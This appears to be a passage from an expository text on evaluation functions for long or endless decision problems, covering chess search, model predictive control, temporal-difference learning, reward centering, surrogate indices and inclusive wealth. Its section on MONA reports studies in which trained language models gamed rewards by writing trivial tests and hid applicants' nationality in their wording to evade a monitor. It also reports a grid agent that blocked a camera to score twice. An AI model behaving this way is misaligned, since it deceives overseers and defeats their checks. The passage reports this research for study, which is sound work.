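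Nau's theorem assumes that errors in different positions are independent and follow the same pattern, and that the search never reaches the end of the game. In chess, the errors are not independent, because two positions a move apart usually share most of their pieces and pawns. Their true values are therefore similar, and errors in their scores tend to occur together. If every leaf's score is half a pawn too high, the moves are still ranked correctly. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of endings with king and rook against king in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but could still improve the choice of move.

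Chess games can also end suddenly, which gives some leaves an exact value. Scores with many possible values also produce fewer ties than just "win" or "loss". *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that a more realistic model of the scoring error is enough to remove the paradox. In practice, chess programs that search deeper almost always play better.

The exception also occurs outside invented games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endings, the African board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found positions in all of them where deeper search led to worse choices. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, this happened in 5.5 to 9.2 percent of the chess positions and 19.7 percent of the puzzle positions. In kalah, the problem occurred throughout the game when players had enough moves to choose from. The puzzle has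 no opponent, so the problem can occur without one. *Thinking Too Much* investigates the same problem in programs that find routes across the maps of commercial computer games.

Zuckerman and colleagues propose tracking the likely error of each backed-up score alongside the score, and stopping early on branches where further search would increase that error. In their experiments, this method made better decisions than ordinary minimax and did not get worse with deeper search.

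### Planning again at every step

A controller of a continuing process can use the same design without an opponent. At each step, it measures the current state and finds the best sequence of actions for the next h steps, counting an end score for the state that the sequence would reach. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the state that actually follows. Engineers call this *receding-horizon control* or *model predictive control*. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has almost the same structure. It also plans over a limited horizon, scores the position reached, and plays only the first move.

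The controller still needs an end score, even though it keeps replanning and never reaches its last planned step, as a simple example shows. Let x be a machine's distance from its target position. At each step the controller chooses a shift u, and the new distance is x′ = x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², where x² penalizes being away from the target and u² penalizes moving. There is no discounting, and the controller aims to minimize the total penalty over an endless run.

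With one step of lookahead and no score for the state it reaches, the controller minimizes x² + u². The present x is already fixed, so the best choice is u = 0, which leaves x unchanged. The same calculation repeats at every step, so the controller never moves. Starting from x = 1, it incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever.

With two steps, the controller minimizes x² + u² + (x + u)², because not moving is again the best choice at the second step. The best first move is u = −x/2, which halves x each time. Starting from x = 1, the first step costs 1.25 and each later step costs a quarter of the one before, so the total is 1.25/(1 − 0.25) = 1.67.

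To find the best possible total, suppose it is Px² from any starting distance x. It must equal the cost of the best first step plus the best total afterwards, so P = 1 + P/(1 + P). This gives P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is P ≈ 1.618. The two-step controller is therefore only about 3 percent worse than the optimum.

Using 1.618x² as the end score makes one step of lookahead optimal, just as Shannon's perfect player needed to look only one move ahead. The table shows the results of one-step lookahead with other end scores.

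| End score | Share of the distance covered each step | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | infinite |
| 0.1x² | 9% | 5.81 |
| x² | 50% | 1.67 |
| 1.618x² | 62% | 1.618 |
| 2x² | 67% | 1.625 |
| 10x² | 91% | 1.84 |

An end score that is too low does far more harm here than one that is too high. The total stays below 2 however far the score is above the correct value, but the total grows without limit as the score approaches zero. A low end score puts too small a penalty on leaving the machine where it is, so the controller keeps delaying the correction.

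Bertsekas gives a general condition that rules out such endless delay when costs can't be negative. The end score of every state must be at least the cost of the best next step plus the end score of the state it leads to. In the example, an end score of Kx² meets the condition whenever K is 1.618 or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since x² fails it and still works well. *Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) surveys research on stability, meaning when such controllers reliably settle down.

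A planner who doesn't know the optimal cost can still find a safe end score by calculating the cost of following a simple policy that works from the leaf onwards. Bertsekas calls this *rollout*. A crude policy for the machine is to jump straight to the target, which costs x² for being away and x² for the move. Using 2x² as the end score lowers the cost of starting at x = 1 from 2 to 1.625, within half a percent of the optimum. Rollout also works in games of chance. The 1996 version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, looked only a few moves ahead, played on from there with a simple player, and scored the resulting position.

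Replanning doesn't prevent the horizon effect either. Suppose the warehouse manager plans 90 days ahead and makes a new plan every ten days. A repair costing 1,000 euros is due on day 85, and the contractor will postpone it by ten days for 100 euros paid now. Postponing appears to save 900 euros, because it moves the repair to day 95, outside the plan. On day 10 the new plan extends to day 100 and includes the repair, so paying another 100 euros to postpone it again appears to save 900 euros. After ten payments the firm has spent 1,000 euros and still owes the repair. Charging 1,000 euros to every leaf at which the repair is outstanding (a negative salvage value) stops this, because postponing then costs 100 euros and saves nothing.

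### How much a wrong end score can cost

With discounting, a planner can put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest error that the end score makes in any state, and assume that the planner predicts consequences correctly and finds the best plan for h steps. The end score enters the calculation after h steps, so its error changes the estimated worth of a plan by at most γʰε. At worst, the planner overrates a poor action by that much and underrates the best one by as much, so a single decision can lose up to 2γʰε. The planner may make the same mistake at every later step. Adding up these losses, with discounting, gives a total of at most

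2γʰε/(1 − γ).

The published results lead to the same formula. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) cites the one-step version, 2γε/(1 − γ). *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) treats h-step lookahead as one-step lookahead with a better score, produced by the other h − 1 steps of planning. Each of those steps multiplies the largest possible error by γ.

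For γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the limit is 38 with one step of lookahead, 14 with 20 steps and 1.8 with 60. If every payoff lies between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a limit of 38 guarantees nothing. The limit becomes useful only when the lookahead is several times the effective horizon of 20 steps. But it describes the worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller. An error that is the same in every state causes no loss, because it doesn't change which plan scores highest.

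When γ = 1, the formula gives no finite limit at any search depth. The factor γʰ stays at 1, so an error at the leaf affects the present decision in full, however distant the leaf is. The factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes infinite, because the planner can repeat the mistake forever and every repetition counts in full. A γ slightly below 1 helps little. Discounting only for a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction gives a γ of about 0.999, and with a hundred years of lookahead the limit is still about 1,800 times the error of the end score.

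This also explains how Nau's result can be true even though the formula improves with every extra step. His games have no discounting, so a false "win" at a distant leaf counts as much as one at a near leaf.

An undiscounted process needs some other protection against inaccurate end scores. The machine example has γ = 1, yet several inaccurate end scores worked well in it. All of them led the controller towards the target, where the true future cost is zero and the scores are correct. In chess, a search that reaches checkmate uses the actual result instead of an estimate. An undiscounted process that never settles or ends has neither protection, so the end score itself must rank the states correctly.

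### Depth or a better score

Halving the largest error of the end score lowers the limit as much as looking about 14 steps further ahead at γ = 0.95, or about 69 steps further at γ = 0.99. If there are three actions at every step and the planner examines every sequence, 14 more steps multiply the work by 3¹⁴, or nearly five million. Using a score that is twice as accurate would then take less computation than searching 14 steps further, even if the score took a thousand times longer to compute.

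Searching deeper takes much less computation when the planner doesn't have to list every sequence. The machine's penalties are simple squares, so each extra step in the plan adds only one line of algebra. Efroni and colleagues note that a planner can work through the states one step at a time, so the computation grows in proportion to the depth and not exponentially. This requires few enough states to work through.

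A planner that looks further ahead also relies more on the model that predicts the consequences. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) includes model errors in the calculation. Suppose γ = 0.95, payoffs are at most 1, end scores are at most 20 with an error of at most 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.01 at each step. As the lookahead grows from one step to twenty, the end score's contribution to the possible error of a single plan falls from 0.95 to 0.36, while the model's contribution rises from 0.19 to about 2.4. At twenty steps, improving the end score would help little compared with improving the model.

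Deep search suits chess programs partly because they have a perfect model, since the rules determine exactly what each move does. Bertsekas reports a general belief that long lookahead contributes more to the success of AlphaZero and similar programs than the score does. Even in AlphaZero the score alone isn't enough, because the moves its neural network can suggest instantly are too inaccurate to play without a search.

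A program can save time by examining only promising moves, as Shannon recommended, but it may discard the best one. Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* recounts that the program Blitz originally rejected some moves in every position based on a quick evaluation. The time saved was often not worth the risk, and its successor, Cray Blitz, which ran on a faster computer, dropped the practice.

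Some faults in a score remain after any practical increase in search depth. Berliner gives an endgame in which White can win by walking the king round the edge of the board to attack two undefended pawns. The programs of his day searched five half-moves and scored a central king higher, so they moved the king to the middle. Once it reached its best-scoring square, they had to move it off again on the next move. The winning walk is much longer than five half-moves, and its early steps all lower the score. Searching a few half-moves deeper wouldn't help, but adding a term for the king's distance from undefended pawns might.

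A designer can look for such faults by running the same search at several depths. If the preferred action keeps changing, either the search is stopping at unsettled positions or the score is missing something that the extra steps reveal. Even if the action stays the same, the score may be missing the same thing at every depth tried, as it was with the wandering king. Shannon wrote that the values of the weights were "open to considerable debate" and recommended determining them by experiment.

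## Learning the score from experience

Shannon guessed that a weak pawn lowers the score by half a point and left the right number to be found by experiment. In chess, an experimenter can check the score against the result of the game. If the process never ends, the experimenter has to check it against later scores, which may also be wrong, or against somebody's judgement.

### From master games to self-play

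In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), the psychiatrist Eliot Slater estimated the value of chess positions from game results. He grouped tournament games between masters by a feature of the position at move 20. In each group, he subtracted Black's wins from White's and divided by the number of games, which gives a value between −1 and +1. Positions with White a pawn ahead were worth +0.27, and positions with Black a pawn ahead were worth −0.21.

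Only 98 of 350 games had a material advantage by move 20, so Slater also looked at mobility, the number of legal moves. The value of a position was roughly 0.086 + 1.658M, where M is White's lead in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1. An M of 0.1 gives a value of 0.25, almost as much as an extra pawn.

These predictions were weak. Random guesses would be wrong by 89 points per 100 games, apparently counting one point for confusing a draw with a win or loss and two for confusing a win with a loss. Using mobility reduced the error to 63 points, and using mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Slater attributed part of the remaining error to the players, who often lost drawn positions and drew won ones. His figures also don't separate the effect of the position from the players' skill. Stronger players tend to get both more mobility and more wins, so a program that pursues mobility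 may gain less than the formula predicts.

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that could correct its weights before a game was over. The program scored positions using 16 weighted terms, which it chose from a list of 38. It saved the score of its current position, made a move, waited for the reply, and then searched several moves ahead from the new position. If the search gave a higher score than the saved one, the terms that had counted in the program's favour gained weight and those that had counted against it lost weight. A lower score had the opposite effect. Samuel relied on the later score usually being better, because searching ahead makes up for some of the faults in a scoring formula.

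However, scores that are checked only against later scores can agree perfectly without measuring how good a position is. For example, a formula that gives every position 0 never needs correcting. Samuel avoided this by adding a term for the lead in pieces that the program could not change. He noted that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

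He also used game results as a check. The learning version played against a version with fixed weights. When the learner won, its opponent copied its weights. After three failures, the program set the learner's largest weight to zero, in case the learner was stuck.

Samuel's early attempts sometimes failed because the score did not favor faster wins. With two kings against one, almost every move keeps the win, so the program could go from one winning position to another indefinitely. He fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move of delay, much as a discount factor does. He reported that after eight to ten hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

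In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon replaced the weighted list with a neural network that learned from games against itself. Version 3.0 had about 50,000 weights and trained on nearly 1.5 million games. In 1998 it lost a 100-game match to the backgammon world champion by only eight points. In 2017, AlphaZero learned its score from the final results of games against itself. The leading chess engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, now also use neural networks to score positions. Stockfish dropped the last of its hand-written formula in 2024, and its developers train its network on a mixture of search scores and game results.

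### Correcting one estimate by the next

TD-Gammon's method, *temporal-difference learning*, also works when no game ever finishes. Suppose a program leaves state s, receives a payoff r and arrives in state s′. With discounting, it changes its score V as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the payoff plus the discounted next score, minus the old score, the same comparison that set the upright robot's value. The step size α is the fraction of this difference that the program corrects each time, for example 0.1. Using the next score this way is called *bootstrapping*.

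For the long-run average, the program also keeps an estimate ḡ of the average payoff:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r − ḡ + V(s′) − V(s)]

ḡ ← ḡ + ηα[r − ḡ + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here η sets how quickly ḡ changes compared with the scores. In both versions, the payoffs serve the same purpose as Samuel's fixed term. Learning can no longer settle on a score of 0 everywhere, because that would be inconsistent with the payoffs.

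If the program keeps following one policy, visits every state often enough and gradually reduces α, the first rule learns the discounted total from each state. The second learns the policy's average payoff and each state's bias, apart from a constant shared by all states. Adding 7 to every V leaves the bracket unchanged, so the rule can't determine that constant, but the program can choose between states without it.

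Consider a loop in which state A pays 3 and leads to B, and B pays 1 and leads back to A. The average is 2. At γ = 0.9, the discounted scores must satisfy

V(A) = 3 + 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.9V(A),

so A is worth about 20.5 and B about 19.5. As with the machine that breaks down, the scores share a large constant, here 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and only the difference of about 1 matters for a choice between them. The average-reward rule gives 0.5 and −0.5, up to a shared constant.

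The program also learns the constant slowly. If both scores start at 0 and α is 0.1, it needs about 440 trips round the loop to get within 1 percent of the constant, but only about 23 to get within 1 percent of the difference.

This does the most harm when the program visits some states less often than others. Suppose the scores of A and B are already correct, and the program finds a third state, C, worth 21.5. C's score starts at 0, rises to 2.15 after one visit, and doesn't pass A's until the 30th. A program that usually picks the highest score will avoid C for a long time, although C is better. If the program subtracts the average payoff of 2 from every payoff, C is worth 1.5 and A is worth about 0.5, so C's score passes A's on the fifth visit.

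### Reward centering

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, recommend this subtraction for discounted learning in general. Their rule keeps the discount factor:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r − ḡ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

At γ = 1, it becomes the average-reward rule, so a designer can move gradually from discounting to averaging while keeping the scores bounded.

In one experiment, jobs with payoffs of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive at a group of servers, and the program has to accept or reject each one. Accepting a low-payoff job may leave no server free for a high-payoff one. The table shows the typical size of the scores near the end of training.

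| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

As γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the uncentered scores grow tenfold, as the formula predicts. They should grow about tenfold again at 0.999, to roughly 2,700, but they reach only 1,434, apparently because the program was still learning the constant when training stopped. Without centering, the program also made worse choices at high values of γ, but with centering it did well all the way to γ = 1.

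The program has to estimate the average payoff, but a simple running average can be wrong when the program explores with one policy while learning the value of another, as programs often do. In a small test by Naik and colleagues, the policy under evaluation earned 0.25 per step, but the policy that gathered the data earned about 0.5, so the running average settled on 0.5. At γ = 0.99, that error of 0.25 shifts every score by 0.25/0.01 = 25, which brings back much of the problem. Updating ḡ with the bracket, as in the average-reward rule, gave a much more accurate estimate.

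Centering is unsuitable for tasks that end. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches an exit. Its average payoff is −1, so subtracting the average turns every payoff into 0, and wandering forever becomes as good as leaving at once. In a continuing process, every policy receives the same number of payoffs per hour, so subtracting a constant can't change which policy has the best average.

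### What restarts change in a continuing task

Wan and colleagues, whose walking robots learned to accept more falls in return for more reward, tested these ideas on a larger scale. Five of their 15 simulated robot tasks had no restarts, five restarted the robot automatically after a fall or a flip, and five let the program decide when to restart. In the main comparison, they ran each of the four algorithms ten times on every task, with three million steps per run. They also used six Atari games, with five million steps per run.

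In Swimmer, occasional random restarts increased the advantage over random behaviour by 370 to 1,384 percent for three of the four algorithms. Part of the reason was that the simulation kept a running total of the front segment's rotation, so in one run the recorded angle drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns. The robot's physical position was not new, but the program had never learned a score for such angles. When Wan and colleagues recorded the angle within a single turn, the same three algorithms improved by a similar amount, 347 to 1,608 percent, without any restarts.

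The penalty for a restart also had an unexpected effect on learning. With a penalty of 1 point per fall, a simulated humanoid trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm fell about 215 times in 10,000 steps. With a penalty of 100 points, it fell about twice, and its reward before penalties stayed at 7.6 per step, so most of the falls under the lower penalty hadn't increased its reward. But on a four-legged robot, the higher penalty reduced the reward for three of the four algorithms.

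Programs that controlled their own restarts often did about as well as programs that were restarted automatically. With the humanoid they did much worse, and one algorithm scored lower than random behaviour with automatic restarts. A program that can lie on the ground indefinitely first has to learn to give up and restart.

Wan and colleagues also added 100 to every reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged but adds 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 to every score at γ = 0.99. Performance collapsed in most tasks, and three of the four algorithms did worse than random behaviour with the automatically restarted humanoid. Reward centering completely prevented this loss of performance.

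Without the extra 100, centering increased the advantage over random behaviour by an average of 8.5 to 158 percent, depending on the algorithm. The 158 percent came almost entirely from one task, Swimmer. Without it, the averages range from 7 to 28 percent, a more realistic estimate of what centering adds to an ordinary robot task.

### Scores from a judge

These methods all assume that the payoffs measure what the designer wants. If they don't, a program can earn a high reward in a way its designer would reject, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Bootstrapping can teach a program to do this over several steps, because it passes the reward for the final step back to the earlier steps that made it possible.

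Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that breaks this connection. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The program learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will improve future prospects. The program gets no credit for rewards that arrive later. The overseer can be a person, a formula or another AI model, but must judge the action without seeing what it led to.

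This is one-step lookahead with the overseer's forecast as the end score. If the forecast equals the true value of the next state, the program acts optimally, like the machine controller with the correct end score. If the forecast equals the value of letting an expert take over from that state, the program does at least as well as the expert, for the same reason that rollout improves on a simple policy.

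Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

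In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. It had learned to hide nationality in its wording, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

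One run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. They think the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

The third environment is a small grid where a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The program can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole to score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's published data that an ordinary program did this in 91.5 percent of cases. The MONA program never did, and completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

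These results show that MONA can prevent cheating over several steps, but the researchers designed the environments to make such cheating possible, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. They also told the coding model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. In another experiment, they expected ordinary training to teach two models to collude in auctions. The models tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

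The main drawback of MONA is that a program won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Training on that disapproval would have made the program weaker with no benefit in return, because in Go the reward measures winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA for cases where neither the measured outcomes nor human checks of the program's steps are reliable, and they didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025.

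A worse overseer reduces the program's performance further. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the grid, the program completed the task less reliably. Letting it count rewards a few steps ahead helped, but letting it look too far ahead brought the cheating back. Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned model of it. In his best run, the program never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the program may have had too little practice.

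Cheating can return if the overseer sees what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the reward from that decision as the approval. The first model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The coding model can still write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers, and any model trained with MONA can gain reward by making its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

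### Choosing what to learn from

| Source of correction | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a finished game | at the end | needs an end, and mixes the worth of a position with the skill of the players |
| Payoff plus the next score | after one step | spreads errors in the next score, and rewards cheating if the payoff is wrong |
| Overseer's forecast | before any consequences | repeats the overseer's mistakes, because no result corrects them |

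Designers can combine these sources, as Samuel did when he corrected weights during play and used finished games to decide which weights to keep. When the payoffs are reliable, bootstrapping has a clear advantage over an overseer, since each new payoff can expose a mistake. A warehouse's accounts are nearly this reliable if the program can't alter them. If the program can influence how people measure its success, it can learn to cheat from the same feedback, and a forecast made without seeing the results may be safer even if less accurate.

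Bootstrapping also only works if payoffs arrive while people can still use them. Engineers can revise their score for a radioactive waste container every year, but if the container won't leak for centuries, most of those revisions will replace one forecast with another.

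## Judging policies by short-run results and by what they leave behind

Public decisions often pose the same problem as the waste container, though over shorter periods. A government that reduces class sizes this year won't know the pupils' lifetime earnings for half a century. If researchers have already followed similar people for long enough, analysts can use those records to predict the long-run outcome from early results. Otherwise, they can try to value what the policy leaves behind, such as skills, machines and forests.

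### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

An early result used to predict a late one is a *surrogate*. Doctors use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and economists use test scores as a surrogate for earnings. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single forecast.

The method requires two data sets. One comes from a new trial and records who received the policy and the early results, but not the late outcomes. The other is older and records both early results and late outcomes, but not who received the policy. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) gives the example of a marketer testing a coupon. The experiment shows how the coupon changes customers' early behaviour, and the marketer's historical records show how early behaviour relates to the long-term outcome.

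Suppose a city wants to know how a job-training programme affects the share of the next nine years that people spend in work. Analysts fit this formula to the older data:

share of nine years worked = 0.10 + 0.4 × share of first year worked + 0.02 × first-year earnings in thousands of dollars

The predicted share is the *surrogate index*. In the new trial, the programme raises the share of the first year worked by 0.10 and first-year earnings by $1,000. Its estimated effect over nine years is therefore 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

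The estimate is correct on average if the formula fits and three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness*: once the analysts allow for people's recorded backgrounds, who gets the programme has nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: among people with the same background and early results, knowing who was in the programme doesn't help predict the late outcome.
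- *Comparability*: people with the same background and early results have the same pattern of late outcomes in both data sets.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two forms of one requirement, that the link between early and late results stays the same. If surrogacy holds, the early results and people's backgrounds together form a state in the sense used for chess, because they include everything about the programme that still affects the outcome. The surrogate index is an evaluation function for that state. Slater fitted his formula to finished chess games in much the same way, and a formula fitted to masters' games may not work for beginners' games.

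In the job-training example, suppose the programme pushes people into jobs that rarely last. Participants then work three percentage points less over nine years than other people with the same first-year results. Surrogacy fails, and the true effect is three points instead of six. Or suppose the trial takes place in a depressed region, where the first coefficient should be 0.2. Comparability fails, and the true effect is four points. The analysts can't detect either error from their data, because they never observe the treatment, the early results and the late outcome for the same person.

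Using several surrogates can reduce the risk. Athey and colleagues compare an informative advertisement with clickbait. Clicks predict purchases if the older data come from informative advertisements, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate helps to tell the two apart.

### Six quarters instead of nine years

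Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped California's welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in the late 1980s assigned 4,405 people in Riverside to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers followed their employment for 36 quarters, or nine years. The programme raised average quarterly employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1.2.

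To see whether the index could have predicted this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results. They fitted the formula to 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme. They then applied it to Riverside's early employment, earnings and welfare records.

| Quarters of early results used | Average effect so far, in points | Index's forecast for nine years, in points |
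|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was 0.3 points below the measured effect. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, almost twice the measured effect, because the effect faded to an average of about 5.3 points over the remaining 30 quarters. For earnings, the index forecast a gain of $239 a quarter, and the measured gain was $249.

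The forecast's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year measurement, but it doesn't include any error from a failed assumption. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. The data alone therefore don't show whether the programme helped or harmed people's employment.

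Athey and colleagues had the complete records, so they could test both assumptions. Surrogacy passed at six quarters. Among people with similar early records, those in the programme later worked only 0.4 points more than the others, a difference chance could easily explain. Comparability failed because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people with similar records elsewhere, a difference chance is unlikely to explain.

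The index may have done well despite this failure because a gap that is the same for everyone makes the predictions for both groups 1.1 points too high, which cancels out when the groups are compared. The test did not cover gaps that vary with people's early results, which would not cancel out.

The conditions were also favourable, because the older data came from the same programme in the same state, and Athey and colleagues already knew the nine-year result when they identified six quarters as enough. An analyst at the time would have seen the forecast rise from 1.1 to 6.1 points without knowing whether it would keep rising. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library that records which surrogates have matched long-term results in which kinds of programme. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists building such a library as an open challenge.

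*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) also studies GAIN, and treats the early measurements as imperfect signs of an unobserved condition. Its index came closer to the true effect when it used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, and when it included earnings and welfare receipt as well as employment. Assuming that the average effect of the first 32 quarters would continue still gave an estimate outside the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-term effect.

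### When the surrogate improves and the patients die

People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave such patients drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes a trial, known as CAST, that tested whether the drugs prevented sudden deaths. The trial included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

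NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial's organizers had already stopped giving the two drugs because of the deaths.

An index based on irregular beats would have predicted that the drugs would reduce deaths. Its formula could have been accurate for untreated patients, since those with fewer irregular beats did live longer. But a patient who had few irregular beats because of a drug was in more danger than one who had few without it, so surrogacy failed. To expose the problem, the analysts would have needed an early measurement of the harm the drugs were doing, rather than a more precise measurement of the beats, and they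 had no particular reason to look for one. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat patients solely to suppress these arrhythmias.

Doctors learned this because the trial counted deaths, and enough patients died within a year. If the harm had taken forty years to appear, the drugs would have looked successful for all that time.

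Technology companies face a milder version of this problem when they use short experiments to predict whether customers will stay. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that many industry participants doubted the assumptions behind surrogate indices on their own platforms. People with plenty of free time use a platform more now and are also more likely to be using it later, so an index fitted to their records may overstate how much increasing use today helps keep people for years. Participants still thought a biased index could be useful for deciding whether to launch a change. That is reasonable if the bias is about the same for every option, but not in a case like CAST, where the surrogate got the direction of the effect wrong.

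### Valuing what remains

Past data can't show how draining a wetland today will affect people two centuries from now, but economists can treat the wetland as part of a country's wealth and estimate how its loss changes later welfare.

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces in a year and subtracts nothing for the assets it wears out or destroys. In *Valuation and Evaluation*, Dasgupta (2000) makes this objection to the closely related gross national product and concludes that it can't reflect a country's future prospects. Net national product does subtract the loss of assets, but in *Net national product, wealth, and social well-being*, Dasgupta and Mäler (2000) argue that even a properly defined net product is suitable only for evaluating policies. They recommend using wealth to compare well-being between dates or countries.

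*Comprehensive* or *inclusive wealth* covers machines and buildings, people's skills, and nature. Each asset is valued at its *shadow price*, the amount one more unit would add to all later welfare. *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2012) shows why a small change in wealth has the same sign as the change in long-run welfare.

Let V be the total discounted welfare from now on, with no final date. Given a forecast of how people, firms and governments will behave, V depends on the stocks the country has today, K₁, K₂ and so on. The shadow price p₁ is the increase in V from one more unit of K₁, with the other stocks unchanged. For small changes in the stocks, therefore,

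ΔV ≈ p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + …

Wealth is W = p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + …, so if the prices stay fixed, its change is

ΔW = p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + …

Because the right-hand sides are the same, a change in the stocks that raises wealth also raises long-run welfare, as long as the change is small enough for the approximation to hold. Some things also improve or worsen with time alone, for example when technology advances abroad. Arrow and colleagues include these changes by treating time as another asset with its own price.

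Wealth is a linear evaluation function for a process with no end, with stocks in place of Shannon's pieces and shadow prices in place of his weights. The weights have an exact meaning here, but they depend on the present state and on the forecast. For example, forest becomes more valuable per hectare as it gets rarer. If a country fells half its forest and the price per hectare doubles, the forest's total value at current prices stays the same. Using the same prices before and after the felling prevents the price rise from hiding the loss.

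Suppose a hectare of wetland prevents 50 euros of flood damage every year, starting this year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.98, its shadow price is 50/(1 − 0.98) = 2,500 euros, so replacing it with a factory worth 1,000 euros lowers wealth by 1,500 euros. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wetland is worth 500 euros, and the same project raises wealth by 500 euros. We can't use these accounts to decide how much weight later people should get, because the shadow prices already depend on that weight.

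Shadow prices also depend on what people will do. If neglect will ruin the wetland in ten years, its shadow price at a discount factor of 0.98 is about 457 euros, and building the factory looks like a good idea. The calculation is right if nobody can prevent the neglect. But a government that can prevent it should compare both projects with a plan that looks after the wetland. Otherwise, it would be using its own expected negligence to justify destroying the wetland.

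Arrow and colleagues don't require the forecast to assume the best policy, which matters because few governments follow it. In a badly managed economy, a shadow price can be negative even when the market price is positive. An extra boat on an overfished lake may sell for a good price but leave everyone worse off, because it speeds up the collapse of the fish stock.

Wealth leaves out what people enjoy during the period. A government choosing between two budgets for the coming year should therefore add the welfare each budget provides during the year to the discounted value of the stocks remaining at the end, called the salvage value.

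### Wealth growth and GDP growth

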